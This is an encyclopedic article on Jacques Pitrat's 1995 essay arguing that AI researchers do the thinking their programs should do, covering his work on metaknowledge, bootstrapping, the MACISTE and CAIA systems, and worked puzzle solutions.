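# Jacques Pitrat's 1995 essay "AI Systems Are Dumb Because AI Researchers Are Too Clever"

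## The essay, its author and AI in 1995

In *AI Systems Are Dumb Because AI Researchers Are Too Clever* (1995), the French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat argued that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do the intelligent part of the work themselves. They analyse a problem, find a good method and write it into a program, which leaves the program little thinking to do. Pitrat wanted researchers to give their systems the means to do that work.

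The essay fills pages 349 and 350 of the September 1995 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. It belongs to a "Symposium on Artificial Intelligence", a print-only collection of short papers by different authors. The page *ACM Computing Surveys, Volume 27* on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists 22 of these papers. Most are three pages long, and the first is "Grand Challenges in AI" by Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner.

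Most of the authors wrote about a single specialty. Two papers concern vision and two concern planning, which means working out sequences of actions. Richard Korf wrote about search algorithms, which explore possible steps towards a solution, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade wrote about fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. Others covered spatial reasoning, language learning or systems of several cooperating programs. A few titles are broader, including William Clancey's "AI: Inventing a New Kind of Machine", but only Pitrat's is about the researchers, an unusual subject alongside papers on image structure and abduction. But titles are weak evidence of what the other authors thought of their profession.

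Pitrat's essay was less odd for the journal. The volume had begun in March with a similar set of short pieces, on a lecture by the complexity theorist Juris Hartmanis. Peter Wegner's *Invitation to discuss the article "On Computational Complexity and the Nature of Computer Science"* (1994) shows how that set came about. Wegner, who was about to become editor in chief, wrote to potential contributors in October 1994 and asked for 500 to 1,000 words each. He suggested twenty topics, several of them about the conduct of research, including whether "demo or die" was a real alternative to "publish or perish". Contributors chose titles such as "Are We Scientists or Engineers?" and "Will Computer Science Become Irrelevant?", and Pitrat's would have fit well among them. It is unclear whether Wegner recruited the AI authors by the same kind of open call.

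### From theorem proving to chess

Pitrat (1934–2019) was over sixty when the essay appeared, and had worked on AI for 35 years. He trained at the École polytechnique, the elite French engineering school, then worked on computing machines at the state's central armaments laboratory. According to Ganascia (2020), in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, he began a doctorate in AI in 1960, four years after the Dartmouth summer workshop, which is usually considered the start of the field. Prade and Haton (2022), in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, call him the first person in France to do AI research. Neither was a pupil of Pitrat's, though Henri Prade also wrote on fuzzy logic in the 1995 symposium.

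For his 1966 thesis, Pitrat wrote a program that proved theorems of logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten the work but carry no guarantee. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had started this line of research ten years earlier with a program called the Logic Theorist. Pitrat's thesis also dealt with metatheorems. A theorem follows from the axioms of a logical system, whereas a metatheorem is a true statement about the system itself. A textbook example is the rule that if Q can be derived by assuming P, then "P implies Q" is a theorem. A program that can use this rule skips steps it would otherwise have to repeat in every proof. Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (EN)*, which opens a journal issue in Pitrat's memory, note that the thesis also dealt with statements about metatheorems.

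In 1967 he moved to the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and stayed until he retired in 2000. In 1968 he presented his next large program, a general game player. Such a program receives the rules of a game as data and has to play whatever game they define, so its author cannot build in advice about any particular game. Cazenave (2020), in *Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, describes it as the first general game-playing system and the paper about it as the founding paper of that branch of AI. Cazenave was a doctoral student of Pitrat's and writes with affection, but 1968 was very early for such work. Pitrat continued to prefer general systems. Baron and Grandbastien, who both belonged to his team, report that he thought one could recognise a little intelligence only in such systems.

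Pitrat worked on chess in the 1970s, when the usual chess program examined a great many possible continuations and chose the best. His 1977 program instead analysed the position on the board, formed a plan from that analysis, and tried the plan out in its internal model of the game. If the plan worked, the program looked no further. If it failed, the program analysed the later position where things had gone wrong and drew up a new plan to repair the fault. It therefore explored only a few lines of play, but followed them far ahead. Prade and Haton report, from Pitrat's own abstract, that some of the combinations it found required looking more than twenty ply ahead, a ply being one move by one player. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tried every continuation to that depth would have to examine more than 10<sup>30</sup> of them.

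An earlier chess program, from 1976, learned from the new combinations it found. It used the rules of chess to reason about why a combination worked, then derived a general rule that it could safely apply in other positions. Cazenave presents both programs as reflecting Pitrat's lasting preference for knowledge over brute force. They also show how far Pitrat had got with the problem he would write about in 1995. The 1977 program made its own plans, but it used a planning method that Pitrat had worked out.

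### Expert systems and metaknowledge

By the early 1980s, the most visible products of AI were expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply it to particular cases. The first was Dendral, which dealt with organic chemistry and dates from the second half of the 1960s. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, came soon after, and many more followed over the next two decades. Quinqueton (2022) recalls in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?* that the popularity of expert systems peaked with XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation and earned the company money.

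An expert system keeps its general knowledge apart from the details of the case. Take a very small one for ailing houseplants. It has two rules:

- Rule 1: if the plant has had too much water, then stop watering it for a week.
- Rule 2: if the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the plant has had too much water.

The owner of a plant enters two facts: the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. The third part of the system, the inference engine, is the program that chooses rules and applies them to facts. It looks for a rule whose conditions all appear among the facts. Rule 1 does not qualify yet, because the system has no fact about too much water. Rule 2 qualifies, so the engine adds that rule's conclusion to the facts. On the second pass rule 1 qualifies too, and the system advises the owner to stop watering. A third pass yields nothing new, so the engine halts.

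The two rules are declarative knowledge because they state what holds without fixing how or in what order a program will use it. Swapping them would not change the advice. An engine of another design could even start from the question of whether the plant has had too much water, work backwards through rule 2, and ask the owner about the leaves and the soil. A programmer could also write the same expertise as a sequence of instructions: ask about the leaves; if they are yellow, ask about the soil; if it is wet, print the advice. This is procedural knowledge because the programmer has fixed in advance how it will be used. It runs fast and may be enough for one narrow purpose, but anyone who later wants to add a disease or ask a different question has to work out again what the program should do and when.

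The order in which the engine tries its rules matters little when there are two, but a great deal when there are thousands, because many may apply at once and most will not lead to a useful result. Suppose some of the plant rules require a laboratory test of the soil. A sensible gardener would first try the rules that require only looking at the plant. This principle is metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, because it is about the rules rather than the plants.

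Every expert system depends on some metaknowledge, if only a policy of taking the first rule that fits. For Pitrat, the difficulty was that the inference engine was an ordinary program, so its author's knowledge of how to use rules well was buried in procedural code. Baron and Grandbastien trace his interest in metaknowledge to this problem, particularly in expert systems with large rule bases. He wanted to take this knowledge out of the engine and write it down as rules too. Quinqueton heard him explain in a 1986 lecture at Montpellier that rules for using rules gradually replace the engine's instructions, and the engine shrinks.

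At least one of Pitrat's doctoral students applied metarules to a commercial problem. Suzanne Pinson's CREDEX (1987) helped bank analysts judge the risk of lending to a company, and it used metarules to govern how its expert rules were applied. Pitrat himself wanted more than better expert systems. At a colloquium in 1982 he had said that the fundamental aim of AI was a general and efficient interpreter of declarative knowledge. Generality and efficiency are hard to combine, because programmers usually make a program efficient by fixing in advance how it will use its knowledge. Pitrat meant metaknowledge to solve this problem, since a system with enough of it could find an efficient way to use its knowledge without a programmer's help. He also hoped that people would one day supply the knowledge in ordinary French or English, which is much easier to imagine for statements than for procedures.

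Pitrat began to put the idea into practice in 1983 with a system called MACISTE, and made the full case for it in 1990 in *Métaconnaissance, futur de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Metaknowledge, the future of artificial intelligence"), a book of some 400 pages that covers philosophy and psychology as well as programming. In it he also complained that conferences judged papers conjunctively, so that a paper had to pass on every count, and that this worked against original and risky research. He preferred a disjunctive model, in which strength on one count could be enough.

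Pitrat then published two shorter books for a wider public, the second in 1995, the same year as the essay. In 1994 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence elected him a Fellow, citing him as a pioneer of AI in France and a teacher, and "for his many valuable contributions involving metaknowledge". He was therefore a senior and well-regarded member of the field when he wrote his critique for the symposium, and he had a constructive programme of his own.

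### A field of specialties

Few colleagues were working in the same direction as Pitrat. According to Prade and Haton, much of AI research specialised in increasingly technical and precise subjects from the 1980s, and even more so in the 1990s, while researchers developed new formal frameworks for representing knowledge. Pitrat's thesis had shown that he had the mathematical training to join them, but he preferred to turn each idea straight into a program and see what it did. Prade and Haton do not take his side. They consider every approach useful in so young a discipline if researchers pursue it rigorously, and Prade's own work on fuzzy logic belongs to the movement they describe.

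Doyle and Dean described the same change more favourably in *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in the same journal in December 1996. It came out of a working group of 18 researchers, three of whom (Ronald Brachman, Thomas Dietterich and Michael Wellman) had written for the 1995 symposium. Doyle and Dean dated a "sea-change" in the field's methods to about 1980. Early researchers had explored loosely defined problems, often in toy domains, while the typical project of the mid-1990s relied on formal theory and careful experiment and dealt with problems of realistic size. Students now had to learn logic, statistics, decision theory and several other subjects to follow the literature. The report divided AI into ten overlapping areas, from knowledge representation to robot movement, and most of the symposium papers fit easily into one or another.

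Doyle and Dean credited this division of labour with much of the field's progress. They reasoned that hard problems require analysis, and that AI had advanced by isolating the subtasks of intelligent behaviour and understanding them one at a time. They could point to neural networks that read Pap smears and AT&T configuration systems that processed orders worth billions of dollars. One program was the best checkers player in the world, and another, running on special-purpose hardware, had seriously challenged the world chess champion. These systems were not dumb in the sense of failing at their tasks, but each did only the task its designers had built it for. Doyle and Dean themselves complained of systems that could only exchange single correct sentences with a user.

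The working group also looked beyond specialisation, observing that much current research was trying to recombine the pieces into integrated systems. It listed "a degree of self-understanding" among the core challenges for the next generation, meaning that a system should know enough about itself to maintain and improve its own knowledge and skills, and to decide how to use its limited resources. Pitrat had been working on that problem since the early 1980s.

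## The argument: researchers do the thinking their systems should do

The essay's text could not be found, so this account reconstructs Pitrat's argument from the title and his other writings, and none of the wording or examples below come from the essay. The fullest source is his 2001 talk "MALICE, notre collègue" ("MALICE, our colleague"). It appears in *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder* (LIP6, 2001), the proceedings of a workshop held by his team at LIP6, a Paris laboratory. In the talk, Pitrat asked whether the intelligence of an AI system lies in the system or in the person who designed and tuned it.

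Pitrat suspected that AI systems are dumb because their designers do the thinking for them. Before writing the program, the researcher has usually found a good way to state the problem and a good way to solve it. The program may then perform very well, but it contains only the conclusions of the researcher's analysis. It cannot repeat that analysis for a different problem, so the researcher has to start again.

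In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) had already made a similar complaint about ordinary software. Their example was that an ordinary payroll program, unlike a knowledge-based one, could not work out how an employee's taxes would change with two more deductions. Pitrat extended the complaint to AI programs and to the knowledge of how to design them.

### A program taken apart

In the 2001 talk, Pitrat went through the design of Rolling Stone, a program by Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer that solves Sokoban. In this puzzle, a worker pushes stones through a maze onto goal squares. The worker cannot pull the stones, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Pitrat admired the program and chose it because its results were excellent and its designers had described each stage of their work.

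Junghanns and Schaeffer first tried an existing general solver, Blackbox. It took seconds to solve puzzles with one or two stones, but it could not cope with their 90 test problems, the easiest of which had six. They then took a standard search algorithm and improved it step by step:

| What the designers added | Problems solved (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Basic search with a simple estimate of the distance to the goal | 0 |
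| A better estimate that gives each stone its own goal square | 0 |
| A table of positions already reached | 5 |
| A preference for pushing the same stone again | 4 |
| Simple patterns that mark a position as hopeless | 5 |
| Series of pushes treated as a single move | 17 |
| A preference for moves that make such series possible | 24 |
| Patterns that the program extracts from its own failures | 48 |
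| A preference for moves connected with earlier ones | 50 |
| Heavier penalties for difficult patterns | 54 |
| Restarts with different settings | 57 |

The largest gain came when Rolling Stone began to learn from its failures, so the program contributed to its own improvement. But its designers had decided that it should learn and what it should learn. They also made delicate judgements, such as keeping the preference for pushing the same stone even though it reduced the score from five to four. They thought the idea was sound and the drop was bad luck, and tests on the finished program confirmed that the idea was sound.

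Pitrat turned each step into a general principle. His rule from the episode of the lower score was to keep a sound idea after a slight drop in performance, but check later that it helps. He pointed out that researchers already knew most of these principles and had often used them on very different problems. A general system could therefore store these principles and design a solver for each new problem itself.

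That was still a proposal. The list shows that researchers can put much of their reasoning into words, but a machine would also have to act on it. To follow the rule about lower scores, for example, it would need a way to tell a sound idea from an unsound one, which the rule doesn't provide.

### Why clever researchers build dumb systems

The Sokoban example suggests how to read the essay's title. A clever researcher sees a good method quickly, and the fastest way to get results is to write it straight into the program. The program then doesn't have to find the method, so the researcher doesn't have to work out how it could be found. A researcher who didn't see the method would have to look for a way to make the program discover it. Skilled researchers are therefore under no pressure to build more intelligent systems, though they still could.

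Pitrat also argued that researchers adjust their programs' settings badly, because most programs have many settings and adjusting them well takes more experiments than a person has the time or patience for. Researchers also cannot fit all the settings into a published paper, which makes it hard for others to reproduce their results. Pitrat thought that people are good at discovering new concepts but machines are better suited to running many experiments and analysing them, so he wanted the system to help with its own design.

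Prade and Haton quote Pitrat's web page, where he wrote that he had come to doubt whether human intelligence could ever create superior artificial beings without outside help. On this view, researchers can solve one problem after another by themselves, but probably cannot reach the field's larger goal that way.

Pitrat also believed that the profession discouraged the alternative. As Baron and Grandbastien (2022) report in *Introduction (FR)*, he wrote in 2017 that a system like CAIA, his "artificial AI scientist", required at least half of a researcher's time for many years, which careers in public research hardly allowed. He also asked how anyone could evaluate or publish on software that improves itself over several years. His 1990 complaint about conjunctive judging applies here. A paper on a Sokoban solver can offer a clear problem, a standard test and a rising score. A self-improving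 system may have no impressive score to report for years, and that weakness alone could get the paper rejected, however original the idea.

These are one man's observations, and his own career is partial evidence against them, since he began CAIA while working for the CNRS. A younger researcher without a secure post might have found it much harder to start such a project.

Roger Schank, an American researcher known for his work on language understanding, also found AI systems dumb. In *Where's the AI*, from the early 1990s, he observed that people call a dog dumb when it fails to learn from its mistakes, and that no system looks very smart if experience never changes it. He concluded that "Real AI means a machine that learns", and admitted that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI, although there had been some interesting attempts.

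Schank's test is whether a system improves with experience, whereas Pitrat asked who had done the analysis. A program might learn steadily because its designer had found exactly the right things for it to learn, as happened in part with Rolling Stone. It would do well on Schank's test, but Pitrat would still credit much of its success to the designer. In practice the two men wanted much the same thing, since Pitrat had written in 1979 that programs would have to discover knowledge for themselves, and so would have to learn.

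### The sum-and-product puzzle

Pitrat returned to the subject on the blog he kept from 2013 to 2019, with a version of a puzzle that the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal had published in 1969. In Quinqueton's retelling, two mathematicians, Alexandre and Claire, have to find two whole numbers between 2 and 100. Alexandre is given only their product and Claire only their sum. Alexandre says he cannot find the numbers, and Claire answers that she knew he couldn't. He replies that he has now found them, and she says she has too. The puzzle is to work out the numbers from this exchange.

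The conversation seems to contain no information, but each remark rules out some of the 4,950 possible pairs.

**Alexandre cannot find the numbers.** His product must split into two permitted numbers in more than one way. The two numbers therefore cannot both be prime. If the product were 15, for example, he would know that they were 3 and 5. Neither number can be a prime above 50. The product of 53 and 12 has no other permitted split, because the next multiple of 53 is 106, which is too large.

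**Claire knew that he couldn't.** She has only the sum, so no pair with that sum can have a product that identifies the pair. This excludes even sums up to 54, which are each the sum of two primes, and odd sums that are 2 more than a prime. Sums from 55 to 197 fail because each has a pair containing a prime above 50, and 198, 199 and 200 fail because the numbers are so close to the limit that their products split in only one way. 51 fails because of 17 and 34, whose product could otherwise only be 2 times 289, and 289 is too large. Ten sums remain: 11, 17, 23, 27, 29, 35, 37, 41, 47 and 53. Together they account for 145 pairs.

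**Alexandre has now found them.** He can work out the same ten sums, so exactly one way of splitting his product must have a sum on the list.

**Claire has found them too.** Among the pairs with her sum, there must be exactly one that would have allowed Alexandre to finish. A sum of 17 passes this test:

| Pair with sum 17 | Product | Another split with a listed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 15 | 30 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
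| 3 and 14 | 42 | 2 + 21 = 23 |
| 4 and 13 | 52 | none |
| 5 and 12 | 60 | 3 + 20 = 23 |
| 6 and 11 | 66 | 2 + 33 = 35 |
| 7 and 10 | 70 | 2 + 35 = 37 |
| 8 and 9 | 72 | 3 + 24 = 27 |

The other nine sums fail because each has at least two pairs that Alexandre could identify from their product. Alexandre can always do this when one number is a power of 2 and the other is an odd prime, because every other split of their product consists of two even numbers, whose sum is even and so cannot be on the list. Six of the sums have at least two pairs of this kind: 11 (4 + 7 and 3 + 8), 23 (4 + 19 and 7 + 16), 27 (4 + 23 and 8 + 19), 35 (4 + 31 and 16 + 19), 37 (8 + 29 and 5 + 32) and 47 (4 + 43 and 16 + 31). Direct calculation shows that Alexandre could also identify two pairs for 29 (13 + 16 and 4 + 25), 41 (4 + 37 and 9 + 32) and 53 (16 + 37 and 21 + 32). The numbers are therefore 4 and 13.

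A short program can make all these checks almost instantly, but first someone must tell it what to check. A constraint solver takes unknowns and conditions on their values as input, but the puzzle is stated as a conversation. A person has to see that "I cannot find them" is about how many ways a product can be split, and that "I knew it" applies to every pair with the same sum. The remarks must also be applied in the right order, because each depends on what the earlier ones ruled out. The solution assumes that both mathematicians reason perfectly and know the limits, and that each knows this about the other.

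Pitrat noticed that the puzzle's solution depends heavily on the limits placed on the numbers. If neither mathematician knows that the numbers stop at 100, the puzzle gains another solution with both numbers below 100, such as 4 and 61. With the limit, Claire could not have made her first remark about a sum of 65, because the numbers might have been 53 and 12, which Alexandre could have identified from their product. Without the limit, he would also have to consider 106 and 6, and could not tell which pair was right.

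Pitrat concluded that formalising a problem takes too much intelligence to be left to humans, and that machines should do it. The puzzle suggests that people easily overlook an assumption, but it does not show that a machine would do better. Pitrat had acknowledged in 2001 that changing the representation of a problem was hard for people, and that he did not expect much from MALICE at this task in the short term.

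### Objections

XCON's success is an obvious argument for building expertise by hand. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began developing this expert system for the Digital Equipment Corporation in the late 1970s. The company's computers came in many combinations, and an order could easily lack a necessary part. XCON checked each order, added what was missing and worked out how the components should fit together. It used thousands of rules written by people, and it made money. The company had little apparent reason to care whether the intelligence came from the program or from the people who wrote its rules. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, also credits expert systems with undeniable successes in industry, finance and medicine, although he wrote his doctoral thesis under Pitrat.

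Pitrat could accept all of this and still doubt how far the method could go. He had explained his doubts in 1979, in a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI. Pitrat wrote that experts' knowledge is often unconscious and comes to mind only when a problem calls for it, so they cannot simply list what they know. XCON avoided the worst of this difficulty because its subject was narrow and well documented, but people still had to write new rules for new products. Paying them made sense for one valuable task, but a general system would need the same effort for every task.

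Others might say that the analysis is the real scientific result, and that it hardly matters whether the program could have produced it. On this view, Rolling Stone is a tool for discovering which methods work on Sokoban and why. Doyle and Dean credited AI's progress to this kind of patient analysis of separate problems. Pitrat partly agreed, calling such projects indispensable because they gave him ideas for the metaknowledge that a general system would need. But he wanted researchers to state the result in a form that a machine could use on the next problem. He did this himself with a second program, which decides whether a logical formula can be made true, and drew three more general principles from it.

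This reply is more convincing for methods than for formulations. Descriptions of Sokoban solutions usually list only the pushes and leave out the worker's walks between them. Someone had to think of this formulation, which makes the search much smaller. Pitrat mentioned it when he explained the puzzle but did not derive a principle from it. If a good formulation is often the hardest part of the work, as his number puzzle suggests, his list left out some of the thinking he most wanted machines to do.

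The argument also leads to a regress, because someone must first write the program that does the researcher's analysis, and this again takes a clever researcher. Pitrat was in this position himself. In 2001 MALICE had 70 rules, and he had also written the instructions for when to consider each one. He hoped that it would create rules itself, but only in the very long term.

Porcheron quotes Pitrat's answer from an article published in 1995, the year of the essay. Pitrat accepted that a computer only does what someone tells it to do. Researchers usually tried to tell it to behave intelligently, he wrote, but they did not yet know how. He proposed telling it to behave more and more intelligently. The first system could then be quite poor, provided that it helped to build a better one. He called this process bootstrapping and expected progress to be slow at first and then to accelerate. Bootstrapping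 removes the logical difficulty, but the first system must be simple enough for a person to write and already good enough to help. According to Porcheron, Pitrat always stressed that finding the minimum metaknowledge needed to start the process was extremely difficult.

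## Pitrat's remedy and what his own programs showed

Pitrat often explained bootstrapping with the history of the hammer, an example that Baron and Grandbastien take from his 1990 book. People used a crude tool to make a better one, then used that to make a better one still. In the 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, Pitrat recommended the method for any task that would be easier if one had already done it.

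Programmers had long used a stricter version of the same process. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code, which the computer can run. Its authors may want to write it in the very language it translates, but then nothing can translate the compiler itself. Porcheron explains the way round this:

1. Write a small compiler in machine code. It handles only a simple part of the language, perhaps with one kind of loop instead of two.
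2. Using only that simple part, write a second compiler that handles a larger part.
3. Translate the second compiler with the first. It can now run.
4. Repeat until a compiler written in the language can handle all of it.

Pitrat applied this technique to languages made of rules. The first engine can be simple and run the rules in the order their author wrote them. A later engine uses metarules to work out a good order.

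Porcheron tested the idea in his thesis, finished in 1990. He wrote 500 metarules, 100 for the starting language and 400 for analysing and compiling rules in the final one. One metarule, for example, detected when the conclusion of one rule could satisfy a condition of another. On about fifteen rules for diagnosing computer faults, his system was much faster than an ordinary inference engine. Pitrat then said he should apply the metarules to themselves, and Porcheron did so with about forty. These ran much faster than in an ordinary engine, and even slightly faster than in the starting engine, which used an order Porcheron had chosen by hand. The system had therefore taken over the choice of order without losing speed. But it had not found any new metarules, and finding them was the harder part of Pitrat's plan.

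Pitrat had the idea of bootstrapping well before the 1995 essay. He presented MACISTE to colleagues in 1985, two years after starting it, and Quinqueton remembers him speaking of "bootstrap", and even "double bootstrap", at colloquia in Strasbourg in 1986 and Caen in 1987. His 1990 book describes how he bootstrapped MACISTE. His French article of 1995 proposed bootstrapping, but it is uncertain whether the essay did too. He later gave longer accounts in English in a 2008 report on CAIA and a 2009 book.

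### MACISTE

MACISTE could not run its rules directly, so it first translated them into the programming language C. Its knowledge of how to translate them was also written as rules, which it translated in the same way. Once one version worked, Pitrat could rewrite some of its rules in a more declarative form and use the existing version to translate them, which is how the inference engine shrank.

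In the 1986 lecture at Montpellier, Pitrat suggested measuring this progress by a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Quinqueton recalls it as the time needed to halve the number of instructions in a program. An engine of 8,000 instructions with a half-life of one year would have 4,000 left after a year and 1,000 after three. Quinqueton gives no figure for MACISTE, so the half-life may have been more of an image than a measurement. It also leaves out the rules that someone has to write to replace the instructions.

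The French programmer Basile Starynkevitch spent about twenty hours studying MACISTE in 2001. His account appears in *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder* (2001), proceedings by Pitrat, Starynkevitch and colleagues that also contain Pitrat's talk on Sokoban. One of his examples is a packet of four rules for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Two rules determine which number is larger, the third divides it by the smaller, and the fourth stops or continues with smaller numbers, depending on the remainder.

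MACISTE turned these four rules into two C programs of 30 and 20 lines. Its record of every place that used the packet showed two kinds of use. Other parts of the system supplied the numbers in any order, but the packet itself, when it repeated the calculation, always supplied the larger one first, so the second program leaves out the comparison. Pitrat's general rules for translation produced this improvement, which a human programmer might well have made too.

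The whole system contained more than 750 such packets and 160,472 lines of C. It could regenerate its C code and compile it in about six minutes. Starynkevitch was impressed that one person had built a system as large as those of whole teams, but he understood very little of it. He printed the rules and the C code of one short packet, named ALCTV, and still had no idea what it did. He doubted that even a full year would let him understand MACISTE well enough to contribute to it.

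His difficulty bears on one of Pitrat's reasons for preferring declarative knowledge, which was that it is easy to examine and change. The system could process any of its rules, but cryptic names and a lack of comments removed much of this benefit for another person. Pitrat called MACISTE's language only partly declarative.

### CAIA and its solver

CAIA extended the plan from using knowledge efficiently to doing research. *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) describes CAIA as five agents, or cooperating programs. The most important were MALICE, which solved constraint problems; MONITOR, which supervised it; and MANAGER, which decided what CAIA would do next. MANAGER also generated the knowledge that MALICE used, ran experiments, invented new problems, looked for anomalies in the results and gathered information for finding bugs.

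CAIA worked for several weeks at a time without help. Pitrat writes in *Artificial Beings* (2009) that he ran it on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. It did not do everything a scientist does, such as writing papers, applying for grants or supervising students.

MALICE was modelled on ALICE, a general solver that Pitrat's former student Jean-Louis Laurière had described in his 1976 thesis. Its rules narrow down the possible values of the unknowns. Pitrat gives a simple example in undated slides titled *Le système CHERCHEUR*. If five different digits from 1 to 9 add up to 16, none of them can be greater than 6, because the other four add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

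MALICE's separate instructions for when to use its rules gave each possible use a priority. It therefore searched among methods as well as among values, which Pitrat called metacombinatorics. An example comes from Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*. The problem is to find positive whole numbers m and n, both below 10<sup>18</sup>, such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034.

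A program that tried every possible n would have to check about 520 million values. CAIA found a short argument instead. The total is even and so is 4m, so 3n² must be even, and therefore n is even. But then n² is a multiple of 4, which makes the left side a multiple of 4. The total is not a multiple of 4, so there is no solution. The argument holds for whole numbers of any size, which trial and error could not establish.

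Even when MALICE had to guess, it could often keep guessing to a minimum. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit. The second column from the left is O + E = O, so E must be 0, or 9 if the column to its right carries a 1. This was the only choice MALICE had to explore before it found the solution and proved it was unique.

MALICE also experimented with its own settings. It would work on the same problem several times, for example ignoring all uses of rules below a certain priority and raising that threshold each time. In his 2001 talk, Pitrat reported that after ten minutes on a problem called P34, MALICE had completed 31 per cent of the search at one threshold and only 1 or 2 per cent at each of the others. It then checked that it could solve the problem at that one setting if it had four times as long. Pitrat suspected that the setting had led MALICE,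 by luck, to consider the unknowns in a better order. This was a useful clue to a weakness in how MALICE usually chose the order, but in 2001 it could not yet make full use of such clues.

The 2008 report includes a comparison between the results of one "life" of CAIA and those of human AI scientists. Its abstract does not give the outcome. The CHERCHEUR slides contain figures for a narrower comparison, between the system and Pitrat himself. CHERCHEUR had the same aim and the same solver as CAIA, and was probably the same system under another name. Pitrat had written one method for deciding when MALICE should use its rules, and the system had learned another. He tried both on 512 problems with a total of 4,862 solutions:

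| | Pitrat's method | Method learned by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions (dead ends in the search) | 149,045 | 117,833 |
| Nodes (points in the search tree) | 829,295 | 712,706 |
| Time in seconds | 11,352 | 16,436 |

The learned method led to 21 per cent fewer dead ends and 14 per cent fewer nodes, but took 45 per cent longer, apparently because it spent more time reasoning in order to guess less. Pitrat wanted elegant solutions with small search trees, and by that standard the system's method was better than his own, though his would have suited anyone who mainly wanted quick answers. It is unclear whether the system had learned from the same 512 problems, which would have given it an advantage.

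These figures are still the best evidence for Pitrat's approach. As of 2001, he had written all the instructions for using MALICE's rules himself. By the time of the slides, which are probably later, the system had created a set of instructions that was competitive with his.

Pitrat also argued in *Artificial Beings* that an artificial being can and must have a conscience. French uses one word, *conscience*, for both consciousness and moral conscience, but he distinguished the two. By consciousness he meant a program's ability to observe its own knowledge and behaviour, and he did not claim that CAIA had feelings. By conscience he meant a way of judging whether its goals and actions were good or bad. He thought this necessary because nobody could foresee everything an autonomous program would do. In 2001 he had proposed a robust module that would supervise the rest of the system and delay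 or forbid dangerous operations, such as permanently deleting parts that had taken a lot of work to create and had long performed well. This is closer to a safeguard for the program's own work than to human morality. Sabah adds that the values in such a module should stay fixed and inaccessible to the system.

### The Saint-Exupéry problem

On his blog in 2019, Pitrat went through CAIA's solution to a puzzle attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. A rectangular box consists of cubes with sides of 1 cm. Its height equals the diagonal of its base, and the area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. How high is the box? If A and B are the sides of the base, C is the height and P is the prime, the conditions are:

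- A × B = 311,850 × P
- A² + B² = C²

Trying values is not enough, because there are infinitely many primes. Quinqueton retells CAIA's solution, which begins with a search for symmetries. Swapping A and B affects neither condition, so CAIA added the condition B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice. It treated the search for symmetries as another constraint problem and solved it with the same methods. Pitrat had listed this as a future improvement in 2001.

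CAIA then checked which numbers could be even. If A and B were both odd, A² + B² would leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which no square does. This leaves three cases.

**If A and B are both even**, their product is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is even but not a multiple of 4, P must be even. The only even prime is 2, so the product is 623,700. There are 30 ways to write this number as a product of two even numbers, such as 3,850 × 162. CAIA tried them all, and A² + B² was never a square.

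**A is even and B is odd.** C must then be odd. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so A², which is C² − B², is a multiple of 8. A must therefore be a multiple of 4. The product is again a multiple of 4, so P is 2. CAIA tried 36 pairs and found no solution.

**A is odd and B is even.** The same argument shows that B is a multiple of 4 and P is 2. Here there are 24 pairs, and two of them work:

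- A = 825, B = 756 and C = 1,119
- A = 1,155, B = 540 and C = 1,275

The box is therefore either 1,119 cm or 1,275 cm high.

Pitrat compared this with a human proof from the French puzzle site Diophante. It starts by writing (C − A)/B as a fraction M/N in its lowest terms. After some algebra, and exchanging A and B if necessary, this gives

A = D(N² − M²), B = 2DMN and C = D(N² + M²),

where D is a whole number and exactly one of M and N is even. The first condition becomes

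2MN(N − M)(N + M)D² = 311,850 × P.

MN is even, so the left side is a multiple of 4 and P is 2. Dividing by 2 leaves

MN(N − M)(N + M)D² = 311,850 = 2 × 3⁴ × 5² × 7 × 11.

Since D² must divide this number, D must divide 45. Quinqueton presents the rest as immediate and lists 3, 5, 9 and 15 as the values of D. But only D = 3 (with M = 7 and N = 18) and D = 15 (with M = 2 and N = 9) lead to solutions. The human proof therefore also ends with a small search to rule out the other values.

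Pitrat found CAIA's solution clearer. Quinqueton agrees that the human solution, though shorter, teaches the reader little, because it depends on three new quantities whose purpose is not obvious at first. But a person without a computer would hardly want to test 90 pairs of numbers. The new quantities are also the most inventive part of either solution, and CAIA introduced nothing comparable. It worked with the unknowns it was given, after a person had turned the story about a box into equations.

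### How much of the work was CAIA's own

According to Sabah, Pitrat wrote none of the 450,000 lines of C that made up CAIA. Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, counted 506,160 lines in a version from February 2016, all generated by the system. That much code would take one person 138 years to write, according to a standard formula for estimating software costs.

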